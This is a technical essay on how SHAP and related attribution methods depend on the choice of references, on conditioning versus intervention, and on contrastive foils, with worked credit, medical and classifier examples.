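More references would not remove the cancellation in the bike-rental model, because the comparisons have different signs. Sampling noise is a separate problem. The official KernelSHAP program gives a warning if a user supplies more than 100 references, but with 100 random references, Merrick and Taly got an attribution of −10 for the hour, although the average over the full data is +3.

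The averaging theorem makes it easy to measure this uncertainty. If s is the standard deviation of the attributions against single references and N is the number of references, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

average ± 1.96 × s/√N

With 100 references, the interval for the hour's attribution ran from −36 to 15, so the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

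The first interval implies that s is about 130 rentals. An analyst would need roughly 7,200 references to distinguish an average of +3 from zero. Adding references narrows the interval around the average but leaves s about the same, because s measures how much the comparisons differ from one another. With the full test set, the analyst can be fairly confident that the average is slightly positive, but the average still describes individual comparisons poorly because they typically differ from it by more than 100 rentals.

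In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured how often a new sample of references changes the explanation. They kept the trained model and the case fixed, drew 100 random background rows five times, and compared every pair of runs. They counted how often the three features with the largest attributions differed by more than a benchmark based on slightly shuffled rankings. For a neural network designed for tables, this happened in 24% to 49% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, but in only 4.4% on German Credit, which has 988. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 background rows instead of 100 reduced the disagreement over the top three from 49% to 19%.

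These rates measure changes in rank, not how often signs flip. For one German Credit applicant, with a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk, two runs produced top-three lists with no feature in common. But all six features that Hwang and colleagues list for this applicant had positive attributions in all five runs. The attribution for savings status, for example, ranged from 0.028 to 0.065. Features with attributions of similar size swap ranks easily, whereas a sign changes only if an attribution crosses zero.

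Users can also reduce the noise by changing the comparison, perhaps without noticing. Instead of sampling rows, software can use k-means to compress the data into 100 representative points. Hwang and colleagues found that the runs then agreed much more closely. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the top three differed from those for the full background by more than the benchmark in 78% to 90% of comparisons. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with k-means and 6% with random rows. The compressed background is a different population, so its attributions can be stable across runs but still be based on a different comparison.

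*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports perfect stability for SHAP on two datasets, where the attributions hardly varied between runs. But an attribution that is identical in every run may still be an average of positive and negative values.

### Choosing the references

Merrick and Taly propose three steps, which they call "formulate, approximate, explain". The person asking first formulates a contrastive question, which determines the references. For example, a refused borrower might ask for a comparison with accepted applicants. The software then calculates attributions against a sample of those references. Finally, the analyst checks that the average does not hide important differences and summarises the results.

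The proposal draws on psychology. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue that people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with alternatives it brings to mind, more than by consulting expectations they already had. Their example is Marty, who is fond of his aunt and given to emotional displays. An observer who knows this may be surprised if Marty does not cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. Past frequencies would make his not crying look normal, but the observer is surprised because they imagine a funeral at which he cries.

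In this theory, the alternatives share whatever features of the event people treat as fixed, and Kahneman and Miller suggest that perhaps half a dozen or fewer are active at once. The mind combines them into a norm, so the theory allows for aggregation, but the most readily available value counts as fully normal even if it isn't the mean. The theory therefore supports choosing relevant references more than averaging over thousands of rows. However, its alternatives come to mind spontaneously, while Merrick and Taly's proposal requires a deliberate choice.

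*The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) tested one of the theory's best-known predictions by repeating three classic experiments in two preregistered studies with 684 participants. As predicted, people again associated more regret with a bad outcome that followed exceptional behaviour than with one that followed routine behaviour. These results concern regret, so they support the use of attributions only indirectly.

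### The average as a foil

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, ask what contrast the standard method offers. By completeness, the attributions explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. But the average may not match the output for any possible case, so nobody who understood the situation would have expected it. For example, the first version of the moving-company model outputs only 0 or 1, but its average output is 0.9. The attributions for an applicant who gets 1 therefore explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.9, which no applicant could get.

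Their second objection is that people do not explain things by averaging all possible contrasts. Their example comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, via a review by Tim Miller. A species of beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. Suppose a beetle has both mutations and long wings. If we compare it with a beetle whose wings did not change, the temperature is the better explanation, because it was necessary and neither mutation was necessary on its own. For a model of this rule and a baseline with none of the three factors, Shapley values divide the credit among all three, with ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation, whereas a person would select one factor.

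Kumar and colleagues direct this second objection at averaging over sets of features, which happens even with a single baseline. The objection can also be extended to averaging over references. If people select a few contrasts that matter to them, giving every row of a dataset equal weight needs a justification.

The averaging theorem partly answers the first objection. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that Merrick and Taly ask a slightly different question, namely why the output is f(x) rather than f(r) for references r from a chosen distribution. If the references are real cases, every foil is an output that someone actually got. In the first moving-company model, being male has an attribution of 0 against the nine in ten references who are men and +1 against the one in ten who is a woman. Each value is the answer to a sensible question, but their average, +0.10, is not the answer to either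 one, so the theorem supports the single comparisons more than the average that software reports.

### Better summaries and better references

Averaging within clusters preserves more information from the individual comparisons than averaging over the whole background, because the references in a cluster give similar attributions. But clustering alone does not specify a contrastive question. An attribution of −0.47 for education against the smallest cluster explains little until someone describes who is in that cluster. The algorithm groups people by their attributions, and these groups may not match any description a user would recognise.

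Another option is to report how much the attributions vary. Merrick and Taly recommend, at a minimum, plotting them and checking the variance and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half). For the sign, reporting the share of references that give a positive attribution would be more direct. In the credit example with p at one half, the average is −1, but this share would show that income helps the applicant against half of the references.

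Such a report has to state what varied. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting a distribution over repeated runs, which shows noise from sampling and, if the analyst also retrains the model, differences between models. *RoSHAP* (2026) resamples the data to estimate a distribution of attributions, then uses it to rank features by how strong and stable they are. It addresses variation between data splits, random seeds and model fits. Neither distribution shows whether a feature helps against some references and hurts against others, because each run has already averaged over its references.

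Choosing relevant references addresses the question directly. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a model's prediction of whether a 67-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and sex accounted for most of his high predicted risk when they compared him with the general population, but neither was important when they compared him with men over 60. They suggest that he may have had no cause for concern. A doctor would usually find the second comparison more useful, because it separates the man's own health from what is true of most older men.

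*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) goes further by selecting the references according to the user's aims and beliefs. One example uses a linear model of diabetes progression and two imaginary patients with identical measurements. Bert refuses to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie refuses to eat less fat, so the method selects different references for them. Body mass index then has the largest attribution for Bert and blood pressure has the largest for Ernie. The attributions of three of the ten features change sign between the two patients. For example, one blood measurement gets +6.6 for Bert and −3.5 for Ernie.

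Watson rejects both the idea that one explanation is best for everybody and the idea that all explanations are equally good. People with different plans can sensibly ask different questions. But Bert's taste in food is no evidence about how the model treats his blood, so each sign is informative only together with its references. The freedom to choose references would also let a lender search for ones that produce a convenient sign. This is a reason to let the person asking choose the references, as Merrick and Taly propose, and to record the choice.

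References can also be too similar to the case. In a linear model, a background centred on the case gives every feature an attribution of 0, because the references' average values equal the case's. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) finds that such a local background gives nonzero attributions only when the model is far from linear. The references need to match the case on the features the user takes for granted and differ from it on those the user is asking about.

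*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that can help find such references by generating counterfactual backgrounds. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) replaces the background with one comparable real case, as estate agents do when they value a house by the sale price of a similar one. In the paper's example of why this might help, an ordinary background distribution gave a house's size of 1,360 square feet an attribution of about −$97,000, but a buyer could not tell from this what size the method had compared it with.

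If the reference is a single real house, the buyer can look it up. Swapping the two houses reverses the sign of every attribution and leaves its size unchanged. If extra floor space adds $20,000 to the first house compared with the second, its absence takes $20,000 from the second compared with the first. Opposite signs no longer cancel as they can in an average, but a single baseline must again be chosen, and another comparable house may give a different sign.

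Even when the references are real, the method runs the model on hybrids of the case and the reference, and Kumar and colleagues point out that some of these hybrids may be unlike anything in the training data.

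## Intervening on features or conditioning on them

Unrealistic hybrids are a problem for interventional value functions. An observational value function avoids them, but it can give a feature the opposite sign for the same model, case and background distribution.

Let X be a random case from the background distribution, and let R be the features that are not in S. The two value functions are

interventional: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR)]

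observational: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR) | XS = xS]

E is an average over the background distribution. The condition after the bar restricts that average to cases that match the applicant on every feature in S. Many papers call the interventional function "marginal" and the observational one "conditional". Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions are equal only when the features are independent.

### A reversal worked in full

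Suppose a credit score falls with the number of credit cards an applicant holds and rises with income. Let x1 be the number of cards and x2 the income, each in standard deviations above the average. The score is

f = −x1 + 3x2

The two features are jointly normal with a correlation ρ of 0.9, so in this example people with high incomes tend to hold more cards. The applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so x = (1, 1) and the score is 2. The average score is 0.

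The interventional calculation replaces an absent feature with its average across everyone, which is 0. The observational calculation uses the absent feature's average among people who match the applicant on the present feature. For standard normal features, people with a value z on one feature average ρz on the other, so people with as many cards as the applicant have an average income of 0.9.

| | Interventional | Observational |
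|---|---|---|
| Neither feature, v(∅) | 0 | 0 |
| Cards only, v(1) | −1 + 3(0) = −1 | −1 + 3(0.9) = 1.7 |
| Income only, v(2) | 0 + 3 = 3 | −0.9 + 3 = 2.1 |
| Both, v(1,2) | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution of cards, φ1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Attribution of income, φ2 | +3 | +1.2 |
| Sum of attributions | 2 | 2 |

For any coefficients β1 and β2, the observational values are v(1) = β1x1 + β2ρx1 and v(2) = β1ρx2 + β2x2. Putting them into the Shapley formula gives

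φ1 = ½(β1x1 + β2ρx1) + ½(β1x1 − β1ρx2) = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

The term β1x1 is the interventional attribution. The rest is a transfer between the two features, which appears in φ2 with the opposite sign and so leaves the sum unchanged. Here the transfer is 0.45 × (3 + 1) = 1.8, which changes the attribution for cards from −1 to +0.8 and the attribution for income from +3 to +1.2. The attribution for cards becomes positive when the correlation exceeds 0.5. As the correlation approaches 1, both attributions approach +1, because the method gives equal shares to features that carry the same information, whatever their coefficients.

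The −1 means that changing only the card count, from average to the applicant's value, lowers the score by 1. The +0.8 measures how learning the card count changes the score someone should expect. If they know nothing else, learning that the applicant has many cards raises the expected score from 0 to 1.7, since people with many cards usually have high incomes. If they already know the income, it lowers the expected score from 2.1 to 2, because the applicant has slightly more cards than that income suggests. The attribution is the average of +1.7 and −0.1, so it too doesn't show that the sign changes.

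### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Conditioning can also give credit to a feature the model does not use. In the first version of the moving-company model, which recommends every man and no woman, the interventional attributions for a man who lifts well are +0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting. Merrick and Taly report observational attributions of +0.05 for each. All the good lifters in the imagined population are men, so learning that the applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, and so does learning that he is a man. Whichever fact comes second adds nothing, so each feature gets half of the 0.10.

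The unused feature can also get a minus sign. Half the population lifts badly, and four-fifths of that half are men. For a man in this group, learning that he lifts badly before learning his sex lowers the expected output from 0.9 to 0.8, and learning it afterwards changes nothing. His lifting gets the average of these two changes, −0.05. He might conclude that the company had marked him down for poor lifting, although the model would have given him the same output if he lifted well.

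Merrick and Taly object that equal attributions hide the bias, because the model relies on sex alone. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven all received nonzero observational attributions.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see a use for this property. A lender may remove a sensitive feature from a model that still depends on it through correlated features, and observational attributions can include the removed feature. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit when they conditioned on it. They concede that such proxies can be found in other ways, such as by checking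 the correlations directly.

### What it means for a feature to be present

The dispute over the two functions arose because SHAP's definition differed from its implementation. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, which are hard to estimate, so their KernelSHAP program used interventional averages as an approximation that would be exact if the features were independent. In 2019, two groups drew opposite conclusions from this discrepancy.

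Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated the independence approximation as the error. They argued that v(S) should resemble the model's output when we know only the features in S, and that the conditional expectation is the natural choice because it predicts that output with the smallest expected squared error. They extended KernelSHAP to dependent features and warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. In their experiments the new method came closer to the "true" Shapley values. But they define the true values by conditioning, so the experiments show that the method estimates those values well but don't test whether conditioning is the right choice.

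Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They distinguish a feature of the applicant from the number entered into the program. A person's income may affect how many cards they hold, but a programmer can change the card entry and leave the income entry alone. This requires only the causal assumption that a program's inputs cause its output. If we set some inputs by hand, the others keep their usual joint distribution, and averaging the output over that distribution gives the interventional value function.

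Their simplest example is a model f = x1 with two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. The ignored input x2 gets an observational attribution of +¼ when both inputs are 1 and −¼ when both are 0. Its interventional attribution is always 0. The observational values are consistent with the Shapley property that a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that this property concerns the value function v, not the model f, and under conditioning, learning x2 changes v. Both sides can therefore cite Shapley's uniqueness theorem. They disagree about whether "present" should mean that the model receives a feature or that an observer knows it.

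### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose using interventional attributions, which are "true to the model", to understand a particular model, and observational attributions, which are "true to the data", when using a model to study the world. They test one case of each.

For the first case, a bank, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their attributions. They then reset up to ten features to their averages in that order and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This test favours the interventional method by design, since in a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly the change in output from resetting one input to its average. The test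 does confirm that the method describes what the model does with its inputs, which is what they wanted for a bank.

The second case is a search for genes that influence a cancer drug's effect. It uses real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. The model fitted to these data is a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by the average size of their observational attributions found more of the 40 true genes than the interventional ranking did. A gene that the Lasso dropped can still be a good candidate for a laboratory test, and conditioning gives it credit because it is correlated with genes the Lasso kept.

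However, they also found that an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, improved the interventional ranking. A researcher who wants correlated genes to share credit can therefore fit such a model and explain it interventionally. Both experiments rank features by attribution and don't measure how often signs flip, but they support the claim that the two value functions suit different tasks.

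Recent work mostly accepts this division. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared the two approaches on several datasets, using each case's nearest neighbours to approximate conditioning. Agreement between the feature rankings, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices and from 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data. Strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, differed most between the two approaches. The paper keeps the interventional approach as its default and recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses the observational approach, on the view that it measures how much a model depends on the information in a feature rather than on the feature's place in the formula.

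In practice, the software's default often determines which method analysts use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP, the widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, offers both an interventional method and one that follows the paths through the trees, and that recent releases default to the interventional one. SHAP values in two reports may therefore measure different things. In the human study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every absent feature independently, which breaks even more of the correlations in the data than the usual interventional method does.

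### Impossible inputs and redundant columns

The main objection to intervening is that it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. In the credit card example, about one in six randomly chosen people has an income more than one standard deviation below average. The interventional calculation pairs those incomes with the applicant's high card count. Among real people with that many cards, such an income would be more than four standard deviations from the usual value. Kumar and colleagues give a case where nearly every hybrid input is impossible. If a third feature is the product of the first two, replacing it alone almost always gives a value that doesn't equal their product.

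This problem does not affect the −1 in the example, because in a linear model, cards have the same effect for every input. A flexible model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its output on them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on the hybrids that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

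In an extreme version of the example, suppose cards and income, in standard deviations, were always exactly equal. The models −x1 + 3x2, x1 + x2 and 2x1 would then give the same output for every applicant, so nobody could tell from data on real applicants which formula the lender used. Yet the sign of the interventional attribution of cards would depend on the formula. For the applicant at (1, 1), it would be −1, +1 and +2 respectively, while the observational attribution would be +1 for all three. A defender of intervening can reply that the formulas still matter, because their outputs would differ as soon as an applicant's records contained an error or the link between cards and income weakened.

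Conditioning has a matching weakness, because its result depends on which columns count as features. Kumar and colleagues add an exact copy of one feature and show that the attributions of the others change, although the model gives the same outputs. If the credit file records income twice and both entries count as features, cards come before both of them in a third of the orders instead of half. The attribution of cards is then ⅓(1.7) + ⅔(−0.1) = +0.5 instead of +0.8. With more than 17 income entries, it would be negative. Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the two value functions as a "catch-22".

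Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an average over exact matches may include only the person being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the case is unique in the data, whichever feature enters first receives the whole difference in output, and all features get equal attributions. In the credit card example, cards and income would each get +1 whatever the model's coefficients. Analysts can instead average over similar people, assume a normal distribution or train another model to estimate the averages. Each option introduces errors that are hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown.

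Conditioning also does not remove the instability that correlated features cause when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two features play symmetric causal roles, conditional attributions can still rank them in opposite orders for equally good models. If the features' effects differ, conditioning can resolve the order.

### Causal and data-manifold compromises

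Several methods try to respect the links between features without crediting every feature correlated with the output. One group keeps the interventional calculation but fills in absent features only with values on the data manifold, the region that real cases occupy. *RelShap* (2026) enforces exact dependencies, such as a column calculated from another. If feature 1 determines feature 2, a hybrid that contains feature 1 must contain the matching value of feature 2. This moves half of feature 2's interventional attribution to feature 1. With the coefficients and case from the credit card example, feature 1 would get −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so enforcing the dependency can by itself reverse a sign.

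Another group of methods uses causal knowledge. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) explains that asymmetric Shapley values give zero weight to any order in which an effect enters before its cause. If there are only two features and one causes the other, only one order remains.

| Method | Attribution of cards | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −1 | +3 |
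| Observational | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Asymmetric, if cards affect income | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Asymmetric, if income affects cards | −0.1 | +2.1 |

Income is more likely to affect the number of cards than the reverse, and if we assume it does, cards get a small negative attribution. The sign now depends on a causal claim that we can't establish from the model or the correlation. Chen, Covert and colleagues regard the need for a known causal graph as the main drawback of such methods, because the graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

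Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show why some causal knowledge may still be necessary. They study observational attributions for an outcome, here whether a patient has diabetes, instead of a model's output. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both the carbohydrates eaten and diabetes raise the glucose reading G:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

C is the carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is random noise. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes in this example, but a large breakfast gets a negative attribution because it accounts for a high reading, so diabetes is less needed to explain it. Under the equation, with the stated noise and a 15% base rate, a patient with a reading of 130 has about a 21% chance of diabetes after an average intake of 60, but about 99% after an intake of 20.

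In a second simulation, with body mass index, glucose and average blood sugar as features, a high body mass index gets a negative attribution although it raises the risk of diabetes. Martin and Haufe also found the same kind of reversal in real protein measurements. To correct this, they observe the feature of interest but set the other features by intervention, which removes the link between breakfast and diabetes through glucose. Breakfast then gets an attribution of 0, and a high body mass index gets a positive one. The method requires a causal graph and two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features.

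They call the negative signs spurious, which is right if a reader wants to know what affects the risk of diabetes. But a doctor who has the glucose reading and wants to estimate the probability of diabetes should still lower that estimate on hearing about a large breakfast, so the minus sign is correct as a statement about evidence.

### Weight of evidence

Statisticians have a separate measure for what a fact is evidence of. The weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good developed, compares how probable a fact is under two rival outcomes. For a loan it is

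W = log[p(fact | default) / p(fact | no default)]

The weight of a fact equals the change in the log odds of default when we learn it. A positive weight means the fact raises the odds of default, so it counts against the applicant. Traditional credit scorecards calculate one weight for each category across the whole population, so a short credit history gets the same weight whatever else is in the applicant's file.

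*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) defines a weight of evidence for each characteristic of an individual applicant. It is the log odds of default given the whole record, minus the log odds given the record without that characteristic. Suppose applicants with the same remaining record default 10% of the time, and learning about this applicant's revolving credit raises the probability to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so revolving credit supplies ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81 units of evidence for default.

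The population-wide weight resembles the step in the credit card example where cards enter first, which gave +1.7, while the conditional weight resembles the step where they enter last, which gave −0.1. The two weights can therefore have opposite signs.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the population-wide weight has the wrong sign in simulated credit records, where they knew the true probabilities. They made a young file, meaning a short credit history, raise the risk for applicants who use little of their available credit and lower it for those who use much of it. Among records where the conditional evidence from file age exceeded 0.25 units in either direction, the population-wide weight had the wrong sign in 72%. For applicants who used more than half of their credit and had files under four years old, the true evidence averaged −0.45, while the population-wide weight averaged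 +0.08.

They built this reversal into the simulation, so the 72% is not an estimate of errors in real lending. For the other characteristics with enough records to judge, the population-wide weight had the right sign at least 90% of the time. Their best method, which estimates the reduced probability by averaging the full model's predictions over similar records, got the sign for file age right in 99% of the records with material evidence. They also applied their methods to real home-equity credit data, but could not check the signs there because the true evidence is unknown.

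Conditional weights do not satisfy completeness. If the same delinquency appears twice in a file, each entry has a conditional weight of zero because the other already supplies the information. Averaging a characteristic's weight over all orders of entry restores completeness. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that this average equals an observational Shapley value if the model's probabilities are correct and the calculation averages probabilities before converting them to log odds. The order of those two steps affects the result. If the log odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, their average is 2, but the average probability corresponds to log odds of 1.05.

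The averaged version again gives credit to unused features. Removing instalment debt from the rule that generated defaults reduced its conditional weight to exactly zero. Its average over all orders fell only from 0.129 to 0.116 for a sample of declined applicants, because instalment debt still indicated financial stress. Neither quantity explains a refusal, which is treated as a separate comparison between the declined applicant and applicants who passed.

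### Whether the foil has changed

Both sets of attributions explain why the applicant scored 2 rather than the average of 0, and both add up to 2, so the reversal from −1 to +0.8 does not come from a different foil. By contrast, moving the income baseline from $40,000 to $70,000 changed the difference to be explained.

By the averaging theorem, an interventional attribution is an average of comparisons with fixed references. Merrick and Taly's results show that an observational attribution is not, in general, the same kind of average over a different population. A feature that the model ignores, such as lifting, gets 0 against any fixed reference, and no weighting of zeros can produce lifting's observational attribution of +0.05. The observational calculation has no fixed set of references, because it discards the people who do not match the applicant each time another feature becomes known.

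For a particular model, some baseline may happen to give the same numbers. In the credit card example, a person with 1.8 for cards and 0.6 for income also scores 0, and comparing the applicant with that person gives +0.8 and +1.2. But this baseline depends on the model's coefficients and does not describe anyone the user asked about.

The reversal is better understood as a change from what moved the model's output to what is evidence about that output. The −1 describes what the model did with the number of cards. The +0.8 describes how learning that number should change the score someone expects, on average over what else they might know. An applicant who wants to know how the lender's model treated their file needs the −1. The +0.8 is useful to someone who sees only part of the file, or who is looking for proxies for a removed feature, but a lender would be wrong to present it as a sign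 that the model rewards holding many cards.

Evidence can still be contrastive in that it supports one outcome over another. Good's measure compares default with repayment, so swapping the two reverses the sign of every weight. The foil here is the other outcome for the same applicant, rather than another applicant's score, as it is with a baseline.

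## Comparing the chosen output with a rejected one

A model that chooses among several options first gives each one a raw score, called a logit. Suppose that changing a feature from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the logit of option A, 1 to that of option B and 3 to that of option C. The change raises A's logit by 1 relative to B's and lowers it by 1 relative to C's. The case, the baseline and the value function are the same in both comparisons, so the sign here depends only on the foil.

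An ordinary attribution explains A's logit by itself and gives the feature +2. The model's behaviour does not determine that number, although it may look like the more basic fact about the feature because it involves no foil.

### Why one logit is not enough

Classifiers usually turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If zA, zB and zC are the three logits, the probability of A is

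pA = exp(zA) / [exp(zA) + exp(zB) + exp(zC)]

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. This is true even if the amount depends on the input. Suppose we build a second model by subtracting 2.5 times the feature from every logit.

| Effect of the feature | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| On the logit of A | +2 | −0.5 |
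| On the logit of B | +1 | −1.5 |
| On the logit of C | +3 | +0.5 |
| On A minus B | +1 | +1 |
| On A minus C | −1 | −1 |

The feature counts for A in the first model and against A in the second, although both models give the same probabilities for every input. The difference zA − zB is the same in both models because it equals the log odds of A against B, which the probabilities determine. A feature that adds 1 to this difference multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

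Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) made the general argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can give a single logit's gradient any pattern without changing the probabilities or the training loss. They conclude that logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own, though much published work relies on them. The rival credit formulas for perfectly matched cards and income could give different results on an erroneous record, but two models that differ only by such an added function give the same probabilities on every input.

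Single-logit maps of trained image classifiers still tend to highlight sensible regions. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also carry information about what images of each class typically look like. They found that training that strengthened this information made the gradients clearer. If they are right, a convincing map may show what a typical dog looks like to the model rather than how the model tells dogs from wolves.

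The offset can invert attributions in practice. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output score backwards through a network and divides it among the units that produced it, so that the shares add up to the score. In the language model GPT-2, the raw logit of the word being explained is around −100. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that LRP then divides up this arbitrary offset, which inverts the attributions. The paper avoids this by subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary or, where a natural foil exists, by explaining the difference between two logits. Subtracting the average removes the offset but makes the average the foil. In the three-option example, the average effect is 2, so A would get 0.

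### The contrast hidden in a probability

Another way to remove the offset is to explain the logarithm of A's probability. Its gradient, or slope, is the slope of A's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the slopes. If the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this is

2 − (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) = 2 − 1.9 = 0.1

The second model also gives 0.1, since −0.5 − (−0.6) = 0.1. We can rearrange the sum to show the foils in it:

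0.3 × (2 − 1) + 0.2 × (2 − 3) = 0.1

This sums the contrasts with B and C, each weighted by the rival's probability. If B and C swapped probabilities, the slope would be −0.1, even though the feature's effect on each logit would not change.

The weights also shift as the feature changes. Suppose the probabilities above hold when the feature is 0. When it reaches 1, they are about 0.43 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.47 for C. The slope was positive at the start, but A's probability has fallen because C gained probability and the unfavourable comparison with C came to outweigh the favourable one with B. With a baseline of 0, the feature's attribution for A's log-probability is about −0.14, while the contrasts with B and C stay at +1 and −1.

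A reader who sees attributions for a probability may have a single alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) warns that the alternative people assume, or foil, may differ from the one the explanation involves, and it recommends making the foil explicit. For example, someone who asks why a company hired one applicant might mean "rather than not hiring them" or "rather than hiring somebody else".

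A prompt word's rank can depend on whether the attribution explains a logit, a log-probability or a probability. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) explained the same generated word in all three ways and compared how each ranked the words of the prompt. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, were 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. The last figure is surprising because, at any one input, the slope of the probability is the slope of the log-probability times a positive number, so the two give the same signs and ranks. Presumably the attributions combined slopes from several inputs, as Integrated Gradients does, and the multiplier varied between them.

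Measuring attributions in probabilities can also hide negative effects. According to *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), logits reveal parts of a language model that push an answer down, but after the softmax, an answer with a low logit and one with an average logit may both have a probability near 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

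Some researchers use the weighted contrast deliberately. Wang and Wang (2022) proposed explaining an image classifier's output by subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' attributions from the target class's, with more weight on more probable classes. For most gradient-based methods, this gives the same pattern as explaining the target's probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated Wang and Wang's tests on a bird species classifier, using photographs for which the model gave the second most probable species a probability above 0.1.

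One test kept only the regions with negative attributions for the second most probable species and blurred the rest, which should make that species less probable relative to the top one. On the intact photographs, the second species averaged 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 0.402 with ordinary maps from GradCAM, a widely used gradient-based method, but fell to 0.199 with the weighted contrast. Filling the removed regions with zeros or average colours instead of a blur moved the share in the same directions. Removing much of a photograph may itself push the share towards one half, but the test removed the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so that cannot explain the gap between them. The negative attributions in the ordinary maps were a poor guide to which regions counted against the second species relative to the top one.

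### Why contrasts are differences

The three-option example found the contrast by subtracting one effect from another. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, prove that under certain conditions nothing else will do. Their frameworks are networks of statements that support or attack one another, and each statement has a numerical strength. They want to measure how much a statement contributes to one conclusion's strength relative to another's. Write φA for a statement's ordinary attribution to conclusion A, and Φ(A, B) for its contrastive attribution to A over B. They ask for three properties:

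- Antisymmetry: Φ(A, B) = −Φ(B, A). Swapping the conclusions reverses the sign.
- Additivity: Φ(A, C) = Φ(A, B) + Φ(B, C). In the three-option example, −1 = 1 + (−2).
- Calibration: if φB = 0, then Φ(A, B) = φA.

If the contrastive attribution depends only on the two ordinary ones and has these properties, it must be φA − φB. The proof adds a conclusion N that has no links to anything else, so φN = 0. Calibration gives Φ(A, N) = φA and Φ(B, N) = φB. By antisymmetry, Φ(N, B) = −φB, and additivity then gives Φ(A, B) = φA − φB. The proof assumes that adding N doesn't change the other attributions. This holds for logits but not for probabilities, because a new option would take some probability from all the others.

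Their introductory example has two features, stripes and being a herbivore, which both support "zebra". Being a herbivore also supports "horse", while stripes count against it. Removing "herbivore" lowers the strength of "zebra" from 0.875 to 0.75 and that of "horse" from 0.5 to 0.25, so the gap between them grows from 0.375 to 0.5. Being a herbivore therefore supports the chosen answer, "zebra" (+0.125), but counts against it relative to the foil, "horse" (−0.125).

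The theorem does not specify which kind of ordinary attribution to subtract. Yin and colleagues show that if attributions measure the effect of removing a statement, a positive contrast guarantees that removing it would narrow the gap between the conclusions. A positive contrast based on gradients or Shapley values does not guarantee this.

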